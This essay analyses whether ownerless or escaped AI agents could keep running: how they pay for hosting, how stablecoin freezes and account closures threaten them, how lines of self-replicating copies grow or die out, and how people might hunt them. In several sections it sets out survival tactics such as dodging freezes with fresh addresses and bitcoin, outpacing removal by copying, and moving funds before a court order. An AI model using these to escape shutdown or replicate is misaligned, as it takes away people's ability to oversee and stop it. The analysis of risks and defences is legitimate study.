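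US rules draw a similar line. Allen and colleagues cite 2013 FinCEN guidance that treats people who only hold and spend virtual currency as users, and applies the duties of a money transmitter only to companies that exchange or administer it. Regulation therefore falls mostly on the companies around a wallet rather than on the wallet itself. Hu and Fangting expect the same for ownerless agents on a blockchain. Since nobody can switch such an agent off, control would shift to the issuers that can freeze its coins and the other services that can refuse to deal with it.

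### Cards for agents, and shops that refuse them

Card networks tie each agent payment to a customer whom a bank has already verified. Visa and Mastercard both announced schemes in 2025 that give an agent a substitute card number linked to its user's account. The user can limit what the agent spends and can still dispute a charge, and the bank can cancel the substitute number without replacing the card.

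Some newer protocols work with either kind of money. *SoK* describes the Machine Payments Protocol, which Stripe wrote with Tempo, a blockchain built for stablecoin payments. The protocol works much like x402 but isn't tied to one payment rail. *SoK* rated it the most mature of the agent payment protocols in early 2026. An agent with no owner could use it to pay in stablecoins, but would need somebody's account to pay by card.

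An agent whose owner had died could use its substitute card number only until the card expired or the bank learned of the death. An owner who wanted the agent to keep running would do better to leave it some cryptocurrency as well.

A seller can also turn an agent away before any payment system is involved. When Amazon blocked Meta's agent Muse, users saw a warning that access by an unauthorised agent broke Amazon's terms. According to Daodu, Amazon complained that Muse didn't identify itself as an AI agent while browsing, and Meta replied that Muse had no access to passwords or payment methods. The users' ability to pay was not in dispute. The document converter has little need to shop at Amazon, but a host could adopt the same rule, and the converter then couldn't buy hosting from it with either a card or a wallet.

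### Does cryptocurrency remove the chokepoint?

Supporters of cryptocurrency often argue that it lets an agent pay without anyone's permission, and the Binance theft gives this some support. Issuers froze about $2.67 billion in stablecoins, but the thieves still held more than 420,000 ether and 18,270 bitcoin, worth about $2.4 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Binance Rocked by $6.3B Crypto Heist as Hackers Drain Wallets*. Bitcoin and ether have no issuer to keep a blacklist, so an agent that converts documents could also keep its holdings in them.

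An agent can also buy what it needs with bitcoin, as Bewick's bot Molty21 did when it paid for a server and model credits. The stablecoin issuer is not strictly a chokepoint, because an agent can avoid it by paying in bitcoin.

A currency without an issuer can still be frozen. Some of the stolen ether was on Arbitrum, a network that processes transactions on top of Ethereum. Arbitrum's Security Council can make emergency changes, and it froze 8,425 ether, worth about $19 million. Ethereum itself has no such council. Halting one rogue contract there in 2016 required a disputed change to the whole network, which Ethereum's users are unlikely to repeat over a small agent's savings.

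The bigger drawback of bitcoin and ether is that their value fluctuates while bills stay fixed in dollars. Wu explains in the Cambridge analysis of AI and blockchains that agents mostly use stablecoins, particularly USDC, because they need predictable prices. An agent that holds $3,000 in bitcoin, spends $10 a day and earns nothing can run for 300 days. If bitcoin loses half its value, as it has done more than once, the agent can run for only 150. The price could also rise, but an agent that has run out of money can't benefit from a later recovery.

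Limited acceptance is also a problem, even for stablecoins. PYMNTS's *Circle CEO Defends Company's Response to Stablecoin Hacks* (2026) reports that only 13% of mid-sized firms say they use them, and cites Federal Reserve research finding that most stablecoins sit idle or circulate within crypto markets. Allen and colleagues also say that cryptocurrency is not widely used for payments. The 13% might be enough when an agent is buying, since it needs only a few suppliers. Low acceptance is a bigger problem when the agent is selling, because most potential customers would have to acquire a stablecoin before they could pay.

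A sensible agent would hold more than one coin, for example by keeping most of its savings in bitcoin and buying stablecoins shortly before its bills came due. If it held only one month's hosting costs, or $300, in USDC, a freeze could cost it at most that amount. Language models seem to choose this arrangement without prompting. Wu cites an experiment in which the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a group that favours bitcoin, gave 36 models 9,000 decisions about money in total. The models chose stablecoins for payments 53% of the time and bitcoin for long-term savings 79% of the time.

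The agent can swap one coin for another without an exchange account by using a liquidity pool, a smart contract that holds several coins and trades them automatically. But a pool mixes all its users' coins. *CeFi vs. DeFi* points out that if Tether blocked a pool's address, every user would lose access to the USDT in it, even those whose own coins were clean. The agent should therefore leave its money in a pool only as long as the swap takes.

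Cryptocurrency frees an agent from depending on one bank, card network or issuer. In exchange, the agent gives up stable prices or some of its suppliers, and a host can still refuse its business.

### How likely is a freeze?

Issuers can freeze any address, but they have little reason to freeze one belonging to a small agent doing lawful work. Tether blacklisted 4,858 addresses holding more than $2.24 billion in twelve months, according to EMM Legal. That is an average of about $461,000 each, roughly 1,500 times the document converter's monthly hosting bill. A few very large thefts raise the average, and issuers do freeze smaller sums, but someone has to notice an address, connect it to a crime or a sanctions list, and request the freeze.

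Suppose ten million addresses hold USDT, a round number for illustration. If Tether blocks about 4,900 of them a year, an address picked at random has about a 0.05% chance of being frozen each year, or 1% over twenty years. An agent that lasts twenty years on average has a 5% chance of failing each year from all causes, so the risk of a freeze would hardly change how long it lasts.

The document converter is more exposed to a freeze than a random address because it takes money from strangers. Daodu warns that an innocent holder can face a freeze after receiving stolen coins in a private trade. The agent could give each customer a fresh address for free, so that a freeze would catch only one payment. It would lose much of this protection if it then gathered the money at one address.

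Such a freeze would count as attrition, since the issuer was pursuing stolen coins and had no view about whether the agent should run. These freezes would become more common if issuers began to screen payments automatically for suspicious patterns instead of waiting for someone to name an address. Such a filter might flag a program that receives hundreds of tiny payments from strangers at all hours.

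Ordinary interruptions are probably more frequent. Wu notes that a failure at Amazon's cloud service in October 2025 took Coinbase, Robinhood and several other crypto platforms offline within minutes, while Bitcoin and Ethereum kept running. An agent with its own key could still have sent money that day, but a host that relied on Coinbase to receive it might have recorded the bill as unpaid, which the agent could avoid by paying a few days early.

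An escaped agent faces a much higher risk of a freeze because people would be looking for its money. Blockchains are public, so anyone who knew one of its addresses, including every supplier it had paid, could trace its payments to other addresses. Its former operator could ask the police to contact Tether, or seek a court order against Circle.

The agent might still move its money in time, because a stablecoin transfer can take seconds and a court order takes far longer. Scott Simons, a detective in Milwaukee County, told ICIJ of more than a dozen cases in which Circle had declined a police request or the court order had come too late. But the thieves in those cases knew that somebody would come after the money. An escaped agent might not know that anyone had found its address, and if the court sealed the case, it would first learn of the freeze when a payment failed.

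## Could a line of copies outlast decay and shutdown?

A frozen wallet is only one of the things that can end an agent, and the agent has to survive all of them. If each cause of death strikes at random, at a constant yearly rate and independently of the others, the rates add up:

chance of surviving t years = e^(−total rate × t)

This is the earlier formula for fatal errors, with a yearly rate in place of a daily chance. A rate of 1.0 means one fatal event a year on average, which gives an agent a 37% chance of surviving the year.

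Nobody seems to have measured these rates for real agents, so the table below uses invented ones to show how they combine. The first column of rates is for ordinary, unmaintained software. The second is for an agent that prevents nine in ten of the failures that money or technical skill can prevent, but can't stop suppliers from closing its accounts.

| Cause | Unattended software, yearly rate | Capable agent, yearly rate | Share of the agent's risk |
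|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | 1.0 | 0.10 | 15% |
| Expired credential | 0.5 | 0.05 | 8% |
| Withdrawn or changed interface | 0.5 | 0.05 | 8% |
| Unrepaired fault | 0.6 | 0.06 | 9% |
| Account closure | 0.4 | 0.40 | 61% |
| Total | 3.0 | 0.66 | |
| Chance of surviving a year | 5% | 52% | |

The ordinary software lasts four months on average, and the agent lasts about eighteen. Account closures make up 13% of the software's risk and 61% of the agent's, although they happen equally often to both. Even if more skill let the agent eliminate the first four causes completely, it would still have only a 67% chance of surviving a year and would last two and a half years on average. To average twenty years, it would also have to cut account closures to an eighth of the assumed rate.

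Cutting account closures by 90% would raise the ordinary software's chance of surviving a year only from 5% to 7%, because something else would almost certainly stop it first. Records of abandoned software would therefore understate how much account closures matter to an agent that has dealt with the other causes.

The formula's assumptions are only roughly right. Hosts probably distrust new accounts most, so the risk of closure may fall as an account ages. One failure can also lead to another, for example when an agent short of money switches to a cheaper model and makes more mistakes.

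### Four levels of independence

Copying offers a way around account closures, because a host that closes one account may remove only one copy. Qu and colleagues sort agents into four levels, which differ in what it takes to stop them:

1. A tool-assisted agent uses accounts, computing power and payment methods that a sponsor supplies. The sponsor can stop it by ending the program or revoking its credentials.
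2. An economically self-sustained agent pays its own way but runs in one place, so its host can still stop it.
3. A replication-persistent agent also installs copies of itself on other servers, so stopping one copy isn't enough.
4. A fully self-sovereign agent also changes its strategies and code when platforms change their rules, so a measure that stopped earlier copies may not stop later ones.

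From the third level on, the survivor is a line, meaning the first copy and all its descendants. Agents need not reach the levels in order. Bewick's bot Molty21 showed a third-level skill when it installed a second bot on a rented server, but it was spending money that someone had given it. An agent at the second level already needs some of the fourth level's ability to adapt, because the next withdrawn interface could otherwise end it.

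Extra copies add little time if the agent never replaces the ones it loses. Suppose ten copies of the capable agent in the table start together. The expected life of the last survivor is the average life of one copy multiplied by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10, or 4.4 years. With a hundred copies, it is only 7.9 years.

Replacing lost copies makes far more difference. An agent that keeps two copies running and takes a week on average to replace a lost one would last about 62 years before losing both at once. If most hosts turned it away and a replacement took ten weeks, it would last about eight years. Both figures depend on the copies failing independently and on the surviving copy always being able to find a new server eventually.

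### Why growth on average isn't enough

Qu and colleagues give a simple condition for a line to persist:

rate of new copies > rate of removals

A copy counts only if it works, and it must also be able to make further copies itself. AISI tests this ability in its "Recursive Replication" task, in which an agent's copy has to repeat what the agent did.

A line can meet the condition and still die out. Say each copy starts 1.2 new copies a month on average and faces 1.0 removals a month. Let q be the chance that a line beginning with one copy eventually dies out. The first event is a removal with probability 1.0 ÷ 2.2, or about 45%, and the line is then over. Otherwise there are two copies, and both of their lines have to die out, which has probability q². So:

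q = 0.45 + 0.55q²

The solution below 1 is q = 1.0 ÷ 1.2, or 83%, which is the chance that a line starting with one copy dies out. If a line starts with several copies, its chance of dying out is 83% raised to the power of the number of copies, so a line that starts with ten has a 16% chance.

| New copies per removal | Starting with 1 copy | Starting with 5 | Starting with 10 | Starting with 25 |
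|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 or fewer | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.2 | 83% | 40% | 16% | 1% |
| 1.5 | 67% | 13% | 2% | Practically none |
| 2.0 | 50% | 3% | 0.1% | Practically none |

Most lines of copies can die out even while the average number of copies per line grows. If each line begins with one copy, and the monthly rates are 1.2 starts and 1.0 removals per copy, nearly half of the lines die out in the first month and about 82% have died out after a year. The surviving lines then have an average of about 61 copies, which brings the average across all lines to eleven.

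The condition is therefore necessary but not sufficient. Qu and colleagues claim only that persistence "becomes practical" when a line meets it. Much depends on the first few weeks, so a line that a sponsor launches as ten copies on ten servers has a far better chance than a line that starts from a single escaped agent.

One removal a month per copy is also a high rate. The capable agent in the first table faces 0.66 fatal events a year, or 0.055 a month. At that rate, a line in which each copy starts a new one every ten months has a 55% chance of dying out if it begins with one copy and a 5% chance if it begins with five. A line needs to copy itself quickly only if something removes copies much faster than attrition does.

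### What the copies have in common

These calculations assume that copies fail independently, but copies of one agent can all fail together. They run the same code, so a library update that stops one document converter from renewing its certificate could break all of them in the same week. If they use the same model through the same account, the supplier can cut them all off at once. When Anthropic disabled Fable 5 in June, having more copies would not have protected an agent whose copies all relied on it.

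Copies that share a wallet have the same problem. They could all become unable to pay if a thief steals the money, its issuer freezes it or a developer withdraws it. Hosts may also notice that several accounts pay from the same address or run identical files, and then close them together.

If events that end the whole line occur at a yearly rate c, then however many copies there are:

chance that the line survives t years ≤ e^(−c × t)

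If one such event happens every ten years on average, a line has at most a 37% chance of lasting ten years and a 14% chance of lasting twenty. The pair of copies that would otherwise last 62 years would last less than nine.

A line can reduce this risk by using different hosts, models and wallets. But the agent then has to test every repair on several setups, and a copy that runs on a weaker model may make a fatal mistake.

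Splitting the money between wallets doesn't make the whole line more likely to run out, provided each copy has its own customers. The agent in the earlier example, with a $200 reserve, had a 37% chance of ever running out. If ten copies each hold $20 and each has the same average surplus and daily variation as that agent, each has roughly a 90% chance of running out. The chance that all ten do is still 37%, as it would be if they pooled the $200. If all ten depend on the same few customers, however, their bad days coincide, and the chance that they all run out approaches 90%.

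### Paying for more copies

Qu and colleagues expect an agent to start a new copy once its savings exceed a replication budget, but they don't say how large that budget is. If it were $600, it would pay for a $300 server for one month and leave $300 in reserve. Each copy would then need $720 a month after paying its own bills to start 1.2 new copies a month, whereas the agent in the Manifund trial earned $1.11 in a month.

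An agent with a surplus of a dollar a day would count as self-funding, but it would need twenty months to save the $600 for a new copy. It would therefore produce 0.05 copies a month, slightly fewer than the 0.055 lost to attrition in the example above. A line of such agents would slowly die out even if nobody tried to stop it.

Cheap agents would need a far smaller surplus to outpace attrition than an agent with a $300 server. The ones on build or die cost about $5 a month each, so $10 would pay for a copy and its second month. A surplus of $1 a month would then support 0.1 new copies a month, nearly twice the rate of attrition, but none of those agents had a surplus.

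Demand also limits the line's size. If its customers spend enough to support ten copies, an eleventh takes work from the others. A line with a fixed upper limit will eventually die out, because a long enough run of bad luck removes every copy. A low removal rate delays this much more than fast copying does. With a limit of ten copies, and 1.2 starts and 1.0 removals per copy per month, a line that begins at the limit lasts only about 17 months on average. With 0.1 starts and 0.055 removals, it would last about 190 years, though some shared cause would almost certainly end it sooner.

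In response to doubts about income, Qu and colleagues argue that an agent need only be profitable in a narrow kind of work, or some of the time. That is reasonable for an agent with savings. A line of copies could also shrink to one when business is poor and grow again later, but until it grew, it would have the same odds of survival as a single agent.

Agents that took over other people's machines without permission would have no hosting bills, so income would limit their copying much less. But the machines' owners, internet providers and the police would then have a reason to remove the copies.

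### Unstoppable agents

Allen and colleagues call agents that nobody can shut down "unstoppable autonomous agents." They describe two ways such an agent could arise. Somebody could release one deliberately, perhaps to do harm, or an agent that provides an ordinary service could escape its confined environment and copy itself.

Allen and colleagues are mainly concerned about agents that hold their own keys and operate on blockchains, where no operator can suspend them. They suggest spending caps, limits on how often an agent can make payments, and circuit breakers that suspend its permissions when its spending suddenly speeds up. These measures would slow copying, since a line of copies has to pay for every new server. But someone would have to build them into the services that agents use, and an agent could look for services without them.

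The evidence does not support the word "unstoppable". Allen and colleagues themselves say that agents cannot yet copy themselves onto outside infrastructure, though they relied on older tests than Palisade Research's. A stronger reason for doubt is that an agent is only as hard to stop as its most easily removed part, and other parties can still cut off its model or freeze its stablecoins.

Allen and colleagues do not resolve how anyone would detect and shut down such an agent when no single party has the authority to do so. They also ask who would be held responsible for it. US financial regulation relies on identifying an operator, and if no human directs the agent's payments, it is unclear whom a regulator could pursue.

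### Agents without owners

Hu and Fangting raise a similar worry about an agent that neither escapes nor copies itself rapidly. In their scenario, the agent keeps trading after its owner dies, with nobody monitoring or correcting it. Its model changes, its memory fills up, and over the years the market rewards whatever behaviour covers its costs. They call the result feral and compare it to free-ranging cats, which kill birds because they thrive without people, even though nothing has gone wrong with them.

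This effect could be stronger in a line of copies. Copies that earn more can start more copies, so each generation would tend to resemble the most profitable members of the last. A line of document converters might last for decades but end up selling something else. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent trying to maximise its income may discover that spam or fraud pays better than honest work, even if its developer didn't intend it to do either. They think training agents to respect legal and ethical limits would reduce this risk but not remove it.

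All this is speculative. Selection can also end a line of copies, as it did for some of Spore.fun's agents. A profitable strategy may soon get every copy banned.

Hu and Fangting add that a single agent with no owner and no natural end would be enough to create the problem. The arithmetic partly supports them. If people launched 10,000 agents, each with the capable agent's yearly risk of 0.66, about 14 would still be running after ten years, even if none copied itself. Any one agent would probably stop within a couple of years, but a regulator should expect a few to last much longer.

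### Anthropic's warning and its critics

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested in September 2026 that AI could hijack "the entire internet" within a year, according to Geo.tv (2026). The next month, Zhou and Freeman (2026) argued in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that small models might be months away from being able to spread across cheap household devices such as TV boxes. A line of copies spreading this way would grow slowly, doubling over days, and would have no central point where anyone could shut it off.

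A line with 1.2 starts and 1.0 removals per copy each month takes about three and a half months to double on average. A line that pays for its own servers could hardly double in days, so a scenario with growth that fast depends on the copies not paying for their machines.

The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) summarises the experiments. A model with 9 billion parameters got itself or another model running on eight of nine types of hardware. A larger model, split across 15 TV boxes, produced 0.39 tokens a second, or about 34,000 a day, which is 7% of what the agent in the earlier hosting example used. In a closed test network of eight machines, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 directed the whole copying process and reached all eight in four of five trials.

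The test machines had no login protection, so Anthropic's researchers call the result an upper bound on success in the real world. The devices were also too small to run GLM-5.2, so it ran on a separate server. The forecast assumes that small models keep improving at their past rate and match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. The Dispute Index notes that the researchers call this a rough estimate.

Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system project, objected that the experiments involved no self-replication, hacking or agency. Michael Bailey, who studies internet worms at Georgia Tech, made a more limited criticism in Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*. A worm copies itself whole onto each machine, whereas Anthropic split a model across several. Bailey expects a real version to install on each device a small program that takes instructions from elsewhere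 in the network.

These objections matter for survival as well as for terminology. In the test network, turning off GLM-5.2's server would have stopped all further copying, so the system did have a central point of failure. A network that takes instructions from a few machines would have the same weakness to a lesser degree. If future small models can do the whole job on the devices themselves, this objection will no longer apply.

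Even then the copies would not be independent, because they would probably rely on the same weaknesses in the same cheap products. A manufacturer that fixed one of those weaknesses could remove most of the copies at once, even though Zhengxiong Li of the University of Colorado Denver, quoted in Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs*, is right that there may be "no single place to shut it down".

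Sceptics have argued that large models would be too conspicuous to spread, because moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would look suspicious (Live Science, *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*). The objection is weaker for small models and hardly applies to the agents in *Personality Self-Replicators*, which copy only their text files.

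Experts disagree more about the size and timing of the danger than about whether it is possible. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw "vendor exaggeration" in Anthropic's post. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp tests AI models, told Engadget that he would have started to worry around the summer of 2027. According to Geo.tv, Jessica Ji of Georgetown University said the likelihood was unknown, neither zero nor certain.

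The experiments suggest that the lack of a data centre may soon be less of an obstacle to copying. They don't show that a line of copies could last for years on devices whose owners replace them, switch them off or install updates.

### Hunted and ignored agents

How long an agent lasts probably depends more on whether anyone is looking for it than on how fast it can copy itself. If people are trying to find and remove it, it can lose copies to them as well as to attrition.

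Hunters who discover one copy may be able to trace others through login keys on its server or its payments on a public ledger. Suppose each running copy starts 1.2 new ones a month, and hunters discover 0.7 copies a month for each one running. The line grows if each discovery removes only one copy, but shrinks if each leads on average to one more, because removals then rise to 1.4 a month for each running copy. Cutting the connections between copies makes them harder to trace, but it also prevents them from sharing repairs or rescuing a copy that has run out of money.

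Ignored and hunted agents need almost opposite strategies. An ignored agent can do well with two or three copies on different hosts, provided it pays its bills and causes no trouble. A hunted agent needs many copies and fast replacement, which require either a large income or machines it doesn't pay for, either of which makes it easier to notice. An ignored agent that starts copying rapidly could become hunted for that reason alone.

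People may never try to hunt down many of the copying agents. One reader of *Personality Self-Replicators* predicts in a comment that people will be happy to have most of them around, because the agents will survive by offering something useful. That seems plausible for a line that earns its money from honest sales, since its customers and hosts benefit from it. Hu and Fangting expect people to defend some ownerless agents, much as they have defended wild horses. The reader's prediction would fail if fraud turned out to be a more reliable source of income than honest sales.

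Some measures would affect agents that nobody is hunting, because a host could adopt them without knowing that a particular agent existed. Qu and colleagues suggest watching for unusual automated renting of servers, making fully automated participation more expensive, and testing whether a customer is human. These measures would raise the rate of account closures, which are already the capable agent's largest risk in the first table.

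Defences against hijacked devices are mostly familiar. Engadget mentions that internet providers responded to Mirai, a 2016 network of hijacked cameras and routers, by notifying customers and restricting infected connections to a short list of safe sites. Bailey recommends installing updates, isolating devices and choosing good passwords. These measures don't depend on predicting what the AI will do next, so they should also work against a line of copies that changes its methods, at least on devices whose owners act on the advice.

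Hunters have to find every copy to end the line. But if they cut it from a hundred copies to one, it is as likely to die out as a line that starts with one copy. At 1.2 starts and 1.0 removals a month, that chance is 83%. If the hunters stop at that point and removals fall to the 0.055 a month of ordinary attrition, it drops below 5%. Anthropic seems to expect that hunting won't always succeed. According to ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026), the company wants people to make devices harder to take over, but also to prepare for replicators that are "here to stay".
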